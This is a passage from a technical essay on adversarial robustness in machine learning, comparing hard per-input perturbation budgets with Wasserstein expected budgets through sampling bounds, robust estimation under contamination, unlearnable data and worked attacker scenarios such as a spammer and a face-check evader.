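Even with matching labels, the number of dimensions is an obstacle. Bai and colleagues use a general result by Fournier and Guillin, which bounds the expected distance between a sample of N inputs and the population by

K × N^(−1/n),

where n is the number of dimensions and K is a constant that depends on n and on the order p. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, with 3,072 pixel values each, N^(−1/n) is about 0.996. Going from one image to 50,000 thus improves the bound by less than half a per cent. Halving it would take 2^3072 times as many images, a number with 925 digits.

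No better proof could remove this problem for every distribution. One counterexample is a population of pure noise, in which each of an image's 3,072 pixel values is independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The points within 0.498 of a given training image in the ℓ∞ norm fill at most 0.996^3072 of the space of possible images, so the points that close to any of 50,000 training images fill at most 23% of it. At least 77% of noise images are therefore more than 0.498 from every training image, and the mean distance between sample and population is at least 0.38, about 12 times the usual budget of 8/255. Photographs have far more structure than noise, so their true distance may be much smaller, but the general rate does not account for that structure.

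Bai and colleagues derive guarantees for unseen data from this result. One of these guarantees bounds the population's worst-case loss by the training set's worst-case loss plus Lε, where L is the steepest slope of the loss. It holds with probability at least 1 − K exp(−KNεⁿ). At ε = 8/255 and n = 3,072, εⁿ is below 10^(−4618), so the guarantee is uninformative for any plausible constant K. Bai and colleagues leave testing these guarantees to future work.

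### Comparing worst cases instead of distributions

For an evaluator, it is enough that the worst-case loss on the sample is close to the worst-case loss on the population, even if the ball does not contain the population. By the duality theorem, each is the minimum, over the multiplier γ, of γεᵖ plus an average of penalised losses. Averages of a bounded quantity converge quickly, whatever the dimension of the inputs.

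Suppose an evaluator fixes a trained model and a penalty weight on distortion before drawing a test set of 10,000 images. If the loss lies between 0 and 1, so does the penalised loss. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, then shows that the population average of the penalised loss exceeds the test average by at most 0.015, with 99% probability. Adding 1.5 percentage points to a certificate computed on the test set therefore makes it valid for the population with the same probability. To pick the best of 100 penalty weights after seeing the results, the evaluator must add 2.1 points instead.

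The same argument applies to the hard budget, because robust error is an average over inputs. The robust error on the test set is a good estimate of the robust error on the population, even though a hard-budget ball around the test set almost never contains the population. Whether the ball contains the population matters only when ε is meant to compensate for sampling error, not when it describes an attacker. Birrell and Shen (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees for Distributionally Robust Optimization with Optimal Transport and OT-Regularized Divergences*, distinguish earlier work that shrinks the radius to zero as the sample grows, to prevent overfitting, from research on adversarial training, which needs a fixed radius.

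### Guarantees for a model chosen on the same data

Training selects a model because it does well on the training set, so the calculation for a single fixed model no longer applies. A guarantee must hold for every model training might have selected, so it depends on how varied those models are.

Lee and Raginsky measure this variety by counting how many models it takes to approximate all the others to a given accuracy at every possible input. The comparison has to include inputs far from the data, because the adversary can move data there. An integral over all accuracies turns these counts into a single number, C. Their theorem assumes that the inputs lie in a set of diameter D, that every loss is between 0 and M, and that no loss rises faster than L per unit of distance. With probability at least 1 − δ, the trained model's worst-case loss on the population exceeds the lowest attainable by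 at most

48C/√N + 48LDᵖ/(√N × εᵖ⁻¹) + 3M√(log(2/δ)/(2N)).

All three terms shrink like 1/√N, so the dimension of the inputs no longer sets the rate, although it can still affect C and D. With L = D = 1 and N = 50,000, the middle term is 0.21 for any mean budget, but 6.8 for a root-mean-square budget of 8/255. With these values of L and D, the loss can vary by at most 1 over the whole set of inputs, so a bound of 6.8 is uninformative. Reducing the term to 0.1 would take 230,000 examples under a mean budget and 234 million under that root-mean-square budget.

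The factor comes from the range of Lagrange multipliers the proof has to cover. Lee and Raginsky show that the optimal multiplier is at most L/εᵖ⁻¹, a bound that grows as ε shrinks unless p = 1. *Theoretical Analysis of Adversarial Learning* (2018) objects that an earlier version of their risk bound became infinite as ε approached zero, and that its replacement does not reduce to the ordinary bound at ε = 0.

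Birrell and Shen's theorems remove this dependence on ε. When the penalty coefficient is high, an adversary barely moves anything, so all high coefficients give almost the same penalised loss and one can represent them all. A finite grid covers the remaining range. For squared distances of at most 1, a slope of at most 10 and an accuracy of 0.01, the grid needs 125,000 coefficients. The bound depends on the logarithm of this number, which is 11.7. The corresponding logarithm for a network with a million parameters is typically in the millions.

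The root-mean-square budget makes learning harder by about as much as two extra parameters would. The hard budget adds no difficulty, because its worst-case loss has no Lagrange multiplier. The large difference between the two constraints in the older bound therefore came from its proof. Birrell and Shen assume a bounded loss with limited slope, labels that the adversary can't change, and an upper limit on the distortion of any permitted move.

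Their theorems also cover constraints between the two main kinds. In one, every input may move, but only the distance beyond δ counts against a shared budget. In another, the adversary may also change the weight of each example. This makes the problem of mismatched labels manageable, since the adversary can turn 47% cats into 50% by reweighting the examples, without relabelling any picture.

Sinha and colleagues prove a guarantee for their penalty method that holds for all models, penalty weights and budgets at once. For a bounded loss that changes smoothly with the model's d parameters, the sampling error with N training examples is of order √(d/N). They also show that the average distance their adversary moves the training inputs converges to the population average at the same rate. With a million parameters and 50,000 examples, √(d/N) is about 4.5 before multiplying by the constants. For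 large networks, a fresh test set gives a far more useful guarantee than any of these theorems.

Gao's 2020 work again uses ε to make up for sampling error. Bai and colleagues describe its result as dimension-free for losses with limited slope and data in which extreme values are rare. Absolute-error regression illustrates how this is possible. A mean budget adds ε‖w‖\* to the loss. The sampling error also grows in proportion to the size of the weights, and it shrinks like 1/√N. A budget of order 1/√N can therefore cover the sampling error for every w, even though the ball is much too small to contain the population distribution.

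A budget can also reveal a weakness that does not show up in any sample. In an example from Lee and Raginsky, the data are uniform between 0 and 1, but future inputs might reach 2. The first of two models always has a loss of 1, while the second has a loss of 0 below 1 and a large loss, say 10, from 1 upwards. Ordinary training always selects the second model. With a hard budget of 0.02, only the top 2% of inputs can reach 1, so the second model's worst-case loss is 0.2 and training still selects it. A mean budget of 0.02 lets the adversary move the top 20% of inputs to 1, which raises the second model's loss to 2, so training selects the first.

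### An adversary who alters the training data

Someone who tampers with training data may also face a limit on the change to each example or on the average change. If the altered data are within ε of the originals, an analyst who knows ε can train against the worst case within that distance of the altered data, which covers the original data. Lee and Raginsky show that this worst-case loss is at least the loss on the original distribution and exceeds it by at most 2Lε.

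The damage from tampering depends on what the analyst wants to estimate. For a mean, the largest possible shift is the same under the hard budget and every expected budget. The mean shifts by the average of the individual moves, which can't exceed the average distance moved, and all of these budgets limit that average distance to ε. An adversary who moves every value up by ε reaches this limit under any of them.

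No estimator can guarantee an error smaller than ε. Suppose the true distribution is some distribution P shifted either up or down by ε. The adversary can turn either one into P, so the analyst sees the same data in both cases, and any estimate is wrong by at least ε in one of them.

Medians behave differently. Suppose the data are uniform between 0 and 1, so the median is 0.5, and let ε = 0.02. Under a hard budget, no value can rise by more than 0.02, so the adversary can raise the median to at most 0.52, which it does by adding 0.02 to every value.

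Under a mean budget, the adversary can leave most of the data alone. To raise the median to 0.5 + s, it needs half of the data at or above that point. A share 0.5 − s is already there, and the adversary can supply the missing share s with the least distortion by moving the values between 0.5 and 0.5 + s up to 0.5 + s. The mean distortion is then s²/2, as in the earlier case of evenly spread distances. Setting s²/2 = 0.02 gives s = 0.2, so the median rises to 0.7. Under a root-mean-square budget, the condition is s³/3 = 0.0004, and the median rises by about 0.106.

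Under the mean budget, an adversary can thus move the median ten times as far as the mean. This reverses the usual advice in statistics, which is to prefer the median because a few extreme values can't move it far. An adversary who may replace 2% of these data with any values can raise the median by only 0.02, but can shift the mean without limit.

### Estimation when every point may have moved

Statisticians have studied estimation under these constraints as Wasserstein contamination. *On Robust Mean Estimation under Coordinate-level Corruption* (2020) credits Zhu, Jiao and Steinhardt (2019) with defining a broad family of distributions for which estimation remains well behaved under such corruption. According to *Solving a Research Problem in Mathematical Statistics with AI Assistance* (2025), the 2019 work and Liu and Loh's *Robust W-GAN-Based Estimation Under Wasserstein Contamination*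 (2021) opened this line of research, with results on means, linear regression and covariance matrices.

When the budget limits the mean distance that values are moved, covariance is harder to estimate than the mean, because squaring gives long moves a disproportionate effect, as in squared-error regression. With 10,000 values of variance 1 and ε = 0.02, moving one value by 200 adds about 4 to the sample variance, and the possible damage grows without limit as the sample grows. If the budget instead limits the root-mean-square distance to ε, the standard deviation can't change by more than ε.

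An analyst who knows that the original data were normal can do much better under the mean budget by choosing the normal distribution closest to the altered data in Wasserstein distance. The true distribution is within ε of the altered data, and the chosen one is at least as close, so the true and chosen distributions are at most 2ε apart. Two normal distributions with the same mean and standard deviations σ and σ′ are about 0.8 × |σ − σ′| apart in this distance. Ignoring sampling error, the estimated standard deviation is therefore wrong by at most about 2.5ε, or 0.05.

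A Wasserstein GAN does this kind of search with neural networks. One network generates artificial data, a second estimates how far that data is from the real data, and training adjusts the first to reduce the distance. *Solving a Research Problem in Mathematical Statistics with AI Assistance* reports that estimators of this type can be nearly minimax optimal, meaning that no other method has a much smaller worst-case error.

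Those results concern the mean budget. In *Minimax Statistical Estimation under Wasserstein Contamination*, Chao and Dobriban (2023) developed minimax-optimal estimators for the root-mean-square budget. They also studied nonparametric estimation, where the analyst doesn't assume that the data come from a particular family, such as the normal distributions, and they developed part of the proof for that case with an AI system.

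### Small shifts and outliers together

Real data sets can contain both small errors everywhere and a few records that are completely wrong. The next table shows how far an adversary can shift three estimates of the centre of a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. The trimmed mean discards the top and bottom 5% of the data and averages the rest. The figures exclude sampling error.

| Estimator | Mean budget of 0.02 | 2% arbitrary outliers | Both |
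|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.02 | no limit | no limit |
| Median | 0.32 | 0.05 | 0.37 |
| Trimmed mean | at most 0.022 | 0.074 | at most 0.096 |

The trimmed mean does reasonably well against both outliers and small shifts, whereas the mean fails against outliers and the median does badly against small shifts. For a single variable, matching sorted values minimizes the average distance that values must move to turn one distribution into another, so an average-distortion budget of ε changes the sorted values by at most ε on average. The trimmed mean averages 90% of them, so it shifts by at most ε/0.9.

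Trimming each variable separately doesn't work well with thousands of variables. If the adversary replaces a random 2% of the data with points that are far out in every variable, the trimmed mean of each variable shifts by about 0.039. With 3,072 variables, these shifts combine into a Euclidean error of more than 2. A good method would detect that the outliers are extreme in all the variables at once, and would do so with a practical amount of computation.

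*Robust Distribution Learning with Local and Global Adversarial Corruptions* (Nietert, Goldfeld and Shafiee, 2024) presents the first polynomial-time algorithm for estimating a distribution under both kinds of corruption. It leaves open whether an efficient algorithm could estimate the mean of a spherical normal distribution with an error close to the sum of the outlier share and the mean budget, up to logarithmic factors. Such an error would not grow with the number of variables. Nietert and colleagues suspected that this might be impossible for efficient algorithms, because related problems have known obstacles.

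Later that year, *Optimal Robust Estimation under Local and Global Corruptions* (Pittas and Pensia, 2024) reported a smaller error against a stronger adversary. Its limit on small shifts uses the sliced Wasserstein distance, which measures movement along one direction at a time. If every point moves by 1 in its own random direction in 3,072 dimensions, the average movement along any fixed direction is about 0.014. A limit of 0.02 per direction therefore allows such moves to be about 1.4 long, roughly 70 times what an ordinary mean budget of 0.02 permits.

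The mean still shifts by at most 0.02, because it can't shift farther than the data points move on average along that direction. Pittas and Pensia add that sliced distances avoid the curse of dimensionality, which made the general sampling rate useless for images.

### Data altered to prevent learning

People sometimes tamper with a data set to make it useless for training. The owner of a photo collection might alter every picture slightly before publishing the collection, so that a model trained on the altered pictures does well on other altered pictures but badly on ordinary ones. Researchers call such data sets unlearnable. Altering data this way can protect privacy, but a dishonest seller could also use the same method to sell a useless classifier as a good one, since it would score well on the altered validation data supplied with it.

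Kumar and colleagues show that their randomised classifier limits this trick. Their theorem bounds the difference in accuracy between two distributions in either direction. In the earlier certificates, the evaluator knew the accuracy on clean images and wanted a bound for altered ones. Here the buyer knows the accuracy on altered validation images and wants a bound for clean ones:

clean accuracy ≥ accuracy on altered validation images − ψ(ε).

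With noise of standard deviation 0.4, the value in the main experiment, and an average Euclidean change of 0.25, ψ(ε) is 24.5 percentage points. A randomised model that gets 70% of the altered validation images right must therefore get at least 45.5% of clean images right, subject to sampling error in the 70% figure. The theorem doesn't depend on how the model was trained.

To apply the theorem, Kumar and colleagues changed an existing attack in two ways. First, they limited the Euclidean size of the change to each image, a hard budget that therefore also satisfies the theorem's mean budget. Second, they had the attacker train its own helper model in advance on unreleased data, then alter each released image independently. The original attack optimised all the changes together with the helper model, so the altered images depended on one another and the validation images were no longer an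 independent sample. As a realistic example of the new version, they describe a camera that uses a fixed model to alter each photograph as it is taken.

On CIFAR-10, the modified attack still worked against an ordinary classifier, which had high accuracy on altered validation images and low accuracy on clean test images. The attack was adapted to target the randomised classifier, but that classifier's two accuracies stayed close even when the changes were large. However, its overall accuracy was substantially lower.

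The guarantee therefore rules out a large hidden gap between validation and real performance, but the changes can still leave a data set from which nobody can learn much. If they also push validation accuracy down to 20%, the bound in the example falls below zero, but the buyer would see the poor result before relying on the model. An ordinary classifier lacks this protection, because a tiny change to an image near its decision boundary can turn a wrong answer into a right one.

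## Which constraint describes a real attacker

A model that withstands an adversary with an expected budget also withstands one with a hard budget of the same size, so preparing for the expected budget may seem prudent. Kumar and colleagues add that real attackers may vary the size of the perturbation depending on the input, which a single limit for all inputs doesn't capture.

A stronger adversary isn't necessarily a more realistic one. An adversary who may replace every input is stronger still, and no model could withstand it. Preparing for a stronger adversary can also increase the error when there is no attack. In the two-class example, this error is 10.0% for the ramp that resists a mean budget, compared with 2.3% for the threshold. The extra attacks that a mean budget allows matter only if someone could carry them out and would want to. The attacker must be able to coordinate across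 many inputs and must want many errors rather than a particular one. The attacker must also be limited by the total distortion across inputs, and a heavily altered input must keep its true label.

We can test these conditions on two attackers. One is a traveller who wants to get past a single face check, where a camera compares her with a watch list. The other is a spammer with 1,000 messages, all of which a filter blocks. Half of them would get through after 2 changed words and the other half after 10. He pays a rewriter 1 cent per changed word and has $50 to spend, enough for 5,000 words, or an average of 5 per message. Altering the 500 easy messages uses 1,000 words, and the remaining 4,000 words get 400 of the others through, so the filter fails on 90% of the messages. Under a hard budget of 5 words per message, only the easy half would get through.

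### Coordinating across inputs

The spammer has all his messages before he sends any, so he can compare them and start with the easy ones. Bai and colleagues similarly assume that the attacker knows the data distribution and alters the whole test set together. The traveller, however, controls only her own face. A guard judges each face separately, so other travellers walking past undisguised don't make a larger disguise any safer for her.

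Some attackers, such as malicious software that alters photographs as a camera takes them, receive many inputs but only one at a time. If the software has the threshold rule's cutoff distance, it can determine whether to alter each photograph without comparing it with the others.

A moderately wrong threshold weakens the attack only slightly. If distances to error are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the mean budget is 0.08, the correct threshold is 0.4 and the robust error is 40%. An attacker who mistakenly sets the threshold to 0.44 uses an average distortion of 0.0968 per input and runs out of budget after 83% of the inputs. The error rate over the whole stream is then 36.4%.

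It is harder to know how far each input lies from an error. Suppose the attacker knows which direction to move each input but not how far. If he moves every input by 0.08, 8% become errors. If he moves a random 20% of them by 0.4, 40% of those become errors, again 8% of the total. No other way of dividing the budget causes more errors, so he causes exactly as many as an adversary with a hard budget of 0.08. The whole advantage of the expected budget, an increase from 8% to 40% errors, comes from knowing which inputs are close to an error.

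If every input is at distance 0.1 from being misclassified, the attacker needs no knowledge of individual inputs, because moving any 80% of them by 0.1 produces an error rate of 80%. An expected-budget adversary can therefore benefit from concentrating its budget on fewer inputs without knowing their distances, but it can exploit differences between inputs only if it can detect them. To estimate the distances, an attacker would normally need access to the model, a close copy of it, or permission to query it many times.

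Kumar and colleagues also use average limits for changes that nobody chooses, such as lighting and weather, which vary with time and place. A hard budget large enough for the foggiest morning would be much too loose for most photographs, so an average is a natural way to describe the change. But the amount of fog in a photograph doesn't depend on how close the photograph is to an error. The effect of fog is therefore more like that of the attacker who can't tell inputs apart, and the worst case under an expected budget may greatly overstate it.

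### Many errors or one in particular

The share of errors is a good measure of success for the spammer, who earns money from every message that gets through, and for someone who wants to discredit a product by lowering its accuracy. The traveller needs one particular error, so only her own distance to error matters. If distances are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and a guard would notice any disguise larger than 0.08, she has an 8% chance of being close enough to get through. The 40% figure for a mean budget would mislead her, because she can't use the budget that other travellers leave unused.

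A gang that needs to get only one member past the camera fits neither constraint well. If the robust error is 8% under a hard budget of 0.08, a gang of 50 has a 98.5% chance (1 − 0.92⁵⁰) of including at least one person who can evade the check. A robust error of 8% is then almost as bad for the defender as one of 40%. To stop the gang, the defender would have to bring the robust error close to zero, whichever constraint they used to measure it.

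Errors may also be worth different amounts. Suppose a fraudster has one invoice worth $1,000 at distance 0.5 from an error and ten invoices worth $50 each at distance 0.1, and can move them by a total of 1. He causes the most errors by altering the ten small invoices, which earns him $500, but he would earn $1,250 by altering the large invoice and five small ones. An expected budget can still describe him, but the evaluator should weight each error by the money it costs.

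### Whether the cost adds up

The spammer's costs add up because he pays by the word, but an expected budget may still not describe him. If each delivered message earns him 8 cents, he loses money on any message that needs 10 changed words. He therefore alters only the 500 easy messages, which costs $10, and leaves the other $40 unspent. The filter fails on 50% of the messages, just as it would against a hard budget of 8 words per message.

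In the penalty form of the attack, an attacker with enough money causes the same errors as a hard-budget adversary whose radius is the earnings per error divided by the price per unit of distance. This radius depends only on the earnings and the price, so it stays the same when the defender changes the model. That is a strong reason to test against a hard budget even when the attacker's costs add up across inputs.

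The spending limit matters only if the attacker would otherwise spend more. If the spammer earns 12 cents per delivered message, he would profit from altering all 1,000 messages, which would cost $60. He has only $50, so the expected budget now gives the right answer, 90%.

If the spammer buys a program that rewrites text automatically, each additional message adds almost nothing to his costs. He may also find one trick, such as replacing letters with similar-looking symbols, that works on every message. In either case, he is limited by how much alteration readers or moderators will tolerate in a single message, which is a hard budget.

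A spammer's risk of being caught can add up across messages even when his spending doesn't. Suppose each changed word carries a 1 in 10,000 chance that the email provider closes his account, and he wants at least a 60% chance of finishing the campaign. He can then change about 5,100 words in total, however he divides them among the messages, so he has a mean budget. If the risk from a message instead grew with the square of the number of words changed in it, he would have a root-mean-square budget. Choosing the order p therefore requires estimating how quickly the attacker's costs or risks rise with the size of each change.

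### Whether a heavily altered input keeps its label

Setting the distance between different labels to infinity stops the adversary from editing a recorded label, but the adversary can still alter an image until its recorded label is wrong. With a hard budget, an evaluator can choose ε small enough to prevent this for almost every image. An expected budget can't guarantee the same, because some images may move much further than ε.

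If pixel values run from 0 to 1, every value is within 0.5 of medium grey, so a move of 0.5 in the ℓ∞ norm can turn any photograph into a blank grey rectangle. A mean budget of 8/255 lets the adversary do this to 6.3% of the images. If the classifier always gives the blank image the same label, the adversary can choose photographs from other classes, and all of them count as errors. Even a classifier that agreed with people on every recognisable picture would then have a robust error of at least 6.3%. Under a root-mean-square budget of 8/255, the minimum would be 0.4%.

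The best attacks don't go this far, because they first change the classification of the inputs nearest the decision boundary. Le and colleagues searched up to 4ε from each image and gave every altered image its original label. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, 4ε is 32/255, or about 12.5% of the range of pixel values. For the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, the longest moves needed are about 18/255 under the root-mean-square budget and 22/255 under the mean budget, according to the constant-density formulas. Changes of 7% to 9% of the range can be easy to see, but most photographs would probably still show the same object. Some of these images are only 32 pixels wide, though, and a few may become ambiguous. An evaluator could show the altered images to people and discard any that they label differently from the originals.

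The assumption is safer for some kinds of input than for others. A criminal can add large amounts of unused data to a malicious program without changing what it does, and a strong colour shift can leave a car recognisable as a car. The assumption fails sooner in spam, because a message with too many changed words no longer advertises anything. If that happens after 6 changes, the spammer can profit only from the 500 easy messages, even if he is able to rewrite more.

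### Protecting each individual

The main argument for a hard budget is that it limits how much an attacker can change each person's data. Suppose a hospital uses a model to read scans, and an attacker alters one patient's scan to support a false insurance claim. A limit on the average change across all scans does little to protect that patient, because the change to their own scan can still be large.

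With n test inputs and a mean budget of ε, an adversary can move one input by nε if it leaves the others unchanged. If ε is 8/255 and pixel values run from 0 to 1, the adversary needs only 32 images to replace one of them completely. With a root-mean-square budget, it can move one input by √n × ε, so it needs 1,017 images to do the same. For a fixed ε, adding images to the test set increases the possible change to any one of them, but a single error adds only 1/n to the average error.

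A mean budget exposes small groups in the same way. If 1% of the inputs are scans from patients with a rare disease, the adversary can move those scans by an average of 100ε. The model could fail on all of these patients while its overall accuracy fell by at most one percentage point.

Testing under a hard budget doesn't by itself protect individuals either, because robust accuracy is also an average. The largest CIFAR-10 network in the earlier comparison kept an accuracy of 70.69% under a hard budget of 8/255, so the budget did not protect at least 29% of the test images, which were either misclassified already or had an error within that distance. A certificate for a particular scan does protect that patient, but only if the attacker stays within the certified radius, and an attacker who can replace the whole file has no reason to do so.

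A defender who cares about individuals therefore needs the certified radius of each input, or at least the share of inputs in each group whose radius is large enough. The overall robust error doesn't provide this information under either constraint.

### Limits on average and limits with certainty

Even with a single input, an average limit lets an attacker gamble. Suppose the traveller needs a disguise of size 0.4 to get past the camera, and her limit is 0.08. She always fails under a hard budget, but a mean budget lets her succeed 20% of the time by wearing the full disguise with that probability and no disguise otherwise. If a guard stops everyone whose disguise is larger than 0.08, this plan never works. If the chance of being caught is proportional to the size of the disguise, the gamble carries the same overall risk as always wearing a disguise of 0.08, and the mean budget describes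 her correctly.

The same gamble matters greatly in watermarking, where an owner hides a message in a work, such as a recording, and an attacker alters the work to make the message unreadable. In *The Gaussian Watermarking Game*, Cohen and Lapidoth (2002) studied how many bits per sample the owner can hide if the chance of misreading the message must fall to zero as the work gets longer. For normally distributed samples, this rate is above zero when the limits on the owner's and attacker's squared distortion hold with certainty, unless the attacker's limit is loose enough to erase the work every time. The rate is zero when the limits hold only on average. The attacker in their proof erases the whole work with a fixed probability and otherwise leaves it alone. If the samples have a variance of 1 and both limits are 0.01, the attacker can erase the work about 0.8% of the time, which causes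 a misreading in at least about 0.4% of cases, however long the work is. With limits that hold with certainty, the owner could hide about half a bit per sample. Cohen and Lapidoth compare their result with earlier ones on jammed communication channels, where average power limits also reduce the achievable rate to zero. The result shows that concentrating distortion can matter even if no work is easier to attack than another, but the rate falls to zero because the chance of misreading is required to vanish. An evaluator who measured average accuracy would see a loss of about 0.4 percentage points, and a pirate would have little use for an erased recording. *Scalar Quadratic-Gaussian Soft Watermarking Games* (2016) also limits average distortion but uses a less strict criterion, in which the receiver only has to estimate the hidden signal with a small average error.

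### Constraints between the two

An evaluator can combine an average limit with a cap on how far any one input may move. The cap can represent the point at which people notice the change or the original label stops being correct, while the average limit represents the attacker's total resources. The next table uses a mean budget of 0.08 and the two sets of distances from earlier.

| Cap per input | Robust error, distances evenly spread from 0 to 1 | Share of mean budget used in that case | Robust error, every distance equal to 0.1 |
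|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 8% | 4% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 20% | 25% | 80% |
| 0.3 | 30% | 56% | 80% |
| none | 40% | 100% | 80% |

With evenly spread distances and a cap of 0.2, the adversary can move every input within 0.2 of an error to that error, which uses only a quarter of its budget. The cap lowers the robust error from 40% to 20%. When every distance is 0.1, the same cap has no effect because the adversary never needs a longer move. A cap therefore prevents very long moves, but the adversary can still leave some inputs alone and concentrate on others.

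For the error loss, the robust error under both limits is the lower of the robust errors under each limit alone. The best attack causes misclassifications in order of the perturbation they require, smallest first, and stops at whichever limit it reaches first. An evaluator who already has both figures can therefore find the combined robust error without running another attack.

This rule doesn't hold for other losses. In the earlier logistic regression example, the worst-case loss is 0.549 under a mean budget of 0.5 and 2.127 under a hard budget of 5. Under both limits, it is only 0.256, because each adversary's best attack violates the other's limit.

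One can also require the altered distribution to lie in two Wasserstein balls at once. For instance, combining a mean budget of 0.08 with a root-mean-square budget of 0.1 reduces the robust error on the evenly spread distances from 40% to 31.1%. The combined constraint discourages long moves without setting a maximum distance.

Intersecting a Wasserstein ball of order 1 with one of order ∞ is slightly different from capping each move, because each Wasserstein distance may use its own transport plan. Suppose the original inputs are equally likely to be at points a or b, and the altered inputs are equally likely to be at a or c, where b and c are each at distance 1 from a and 1.8 from each other. Moving b to c and leaving a in place gives an average distance of 0.9 but includes a move of 1.8. Moving a to c and b to a keeps every move to 1 but gives an average distance of 1. The altered distribution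 therefore lies in the order-1 ball of radius 0.9 and the order-∞ ball of radius 1, although no single plan satisfies both limits. For the error loss, the two versions still give the same robust error, since the best attack satisfies both limits with one plan.

A defender might also give each input its own hard budget, for example by allowing larger changes to a busy street scene than to a clear sky, where people notice small marks. The adversary can't move budget from one input to another, so variation in the budgets need not increase the damage. If a random half of the evenly spread inputs have a budget of 0.04 and the rest have 0.12, the average is 0.08 and the robust error is (4% + 12%)/2 = 8%, the same as with a uniform budget. An adversary who could allocate the same average budget freely could reach 40%. Pydi and Jog's separate expected budget for each class lies between these cases.

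Finally, an evaluator can limit the probability of a large move. The adversary may then move every input by up to r, and a share δ of the inputs any distance. If every input can reach an error somewhere, the robust error is the share of inputs within r of an error plus δ, up to a maximum of 100%. With r = 0.08 and δ = 2%, this gives 10% for the evenly spread distances and 2% when every distance is 0.1. The second figure is far below the 80% for a mean budget of 0.08, because the adversary can move only 2% of the inputs farther than 0.08.

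Cohen and Lapidoth mention a related rule in watermarking that lets the owner exceed the distortion limit with a probability that shrinks exponentially as the work gets longer. In machine learning, such a limit suits an attacker who has taken over a few cameras or user accounts and can replace everything they send, but can make only slight changes elsewhere. The defender can then estimate δ from the number of cameras or accounts an attacker could plausibly control. A mean budget would be harder to justify here, because replacing an image on a compromised camera takes the attacker no more effort than changing one pixel.
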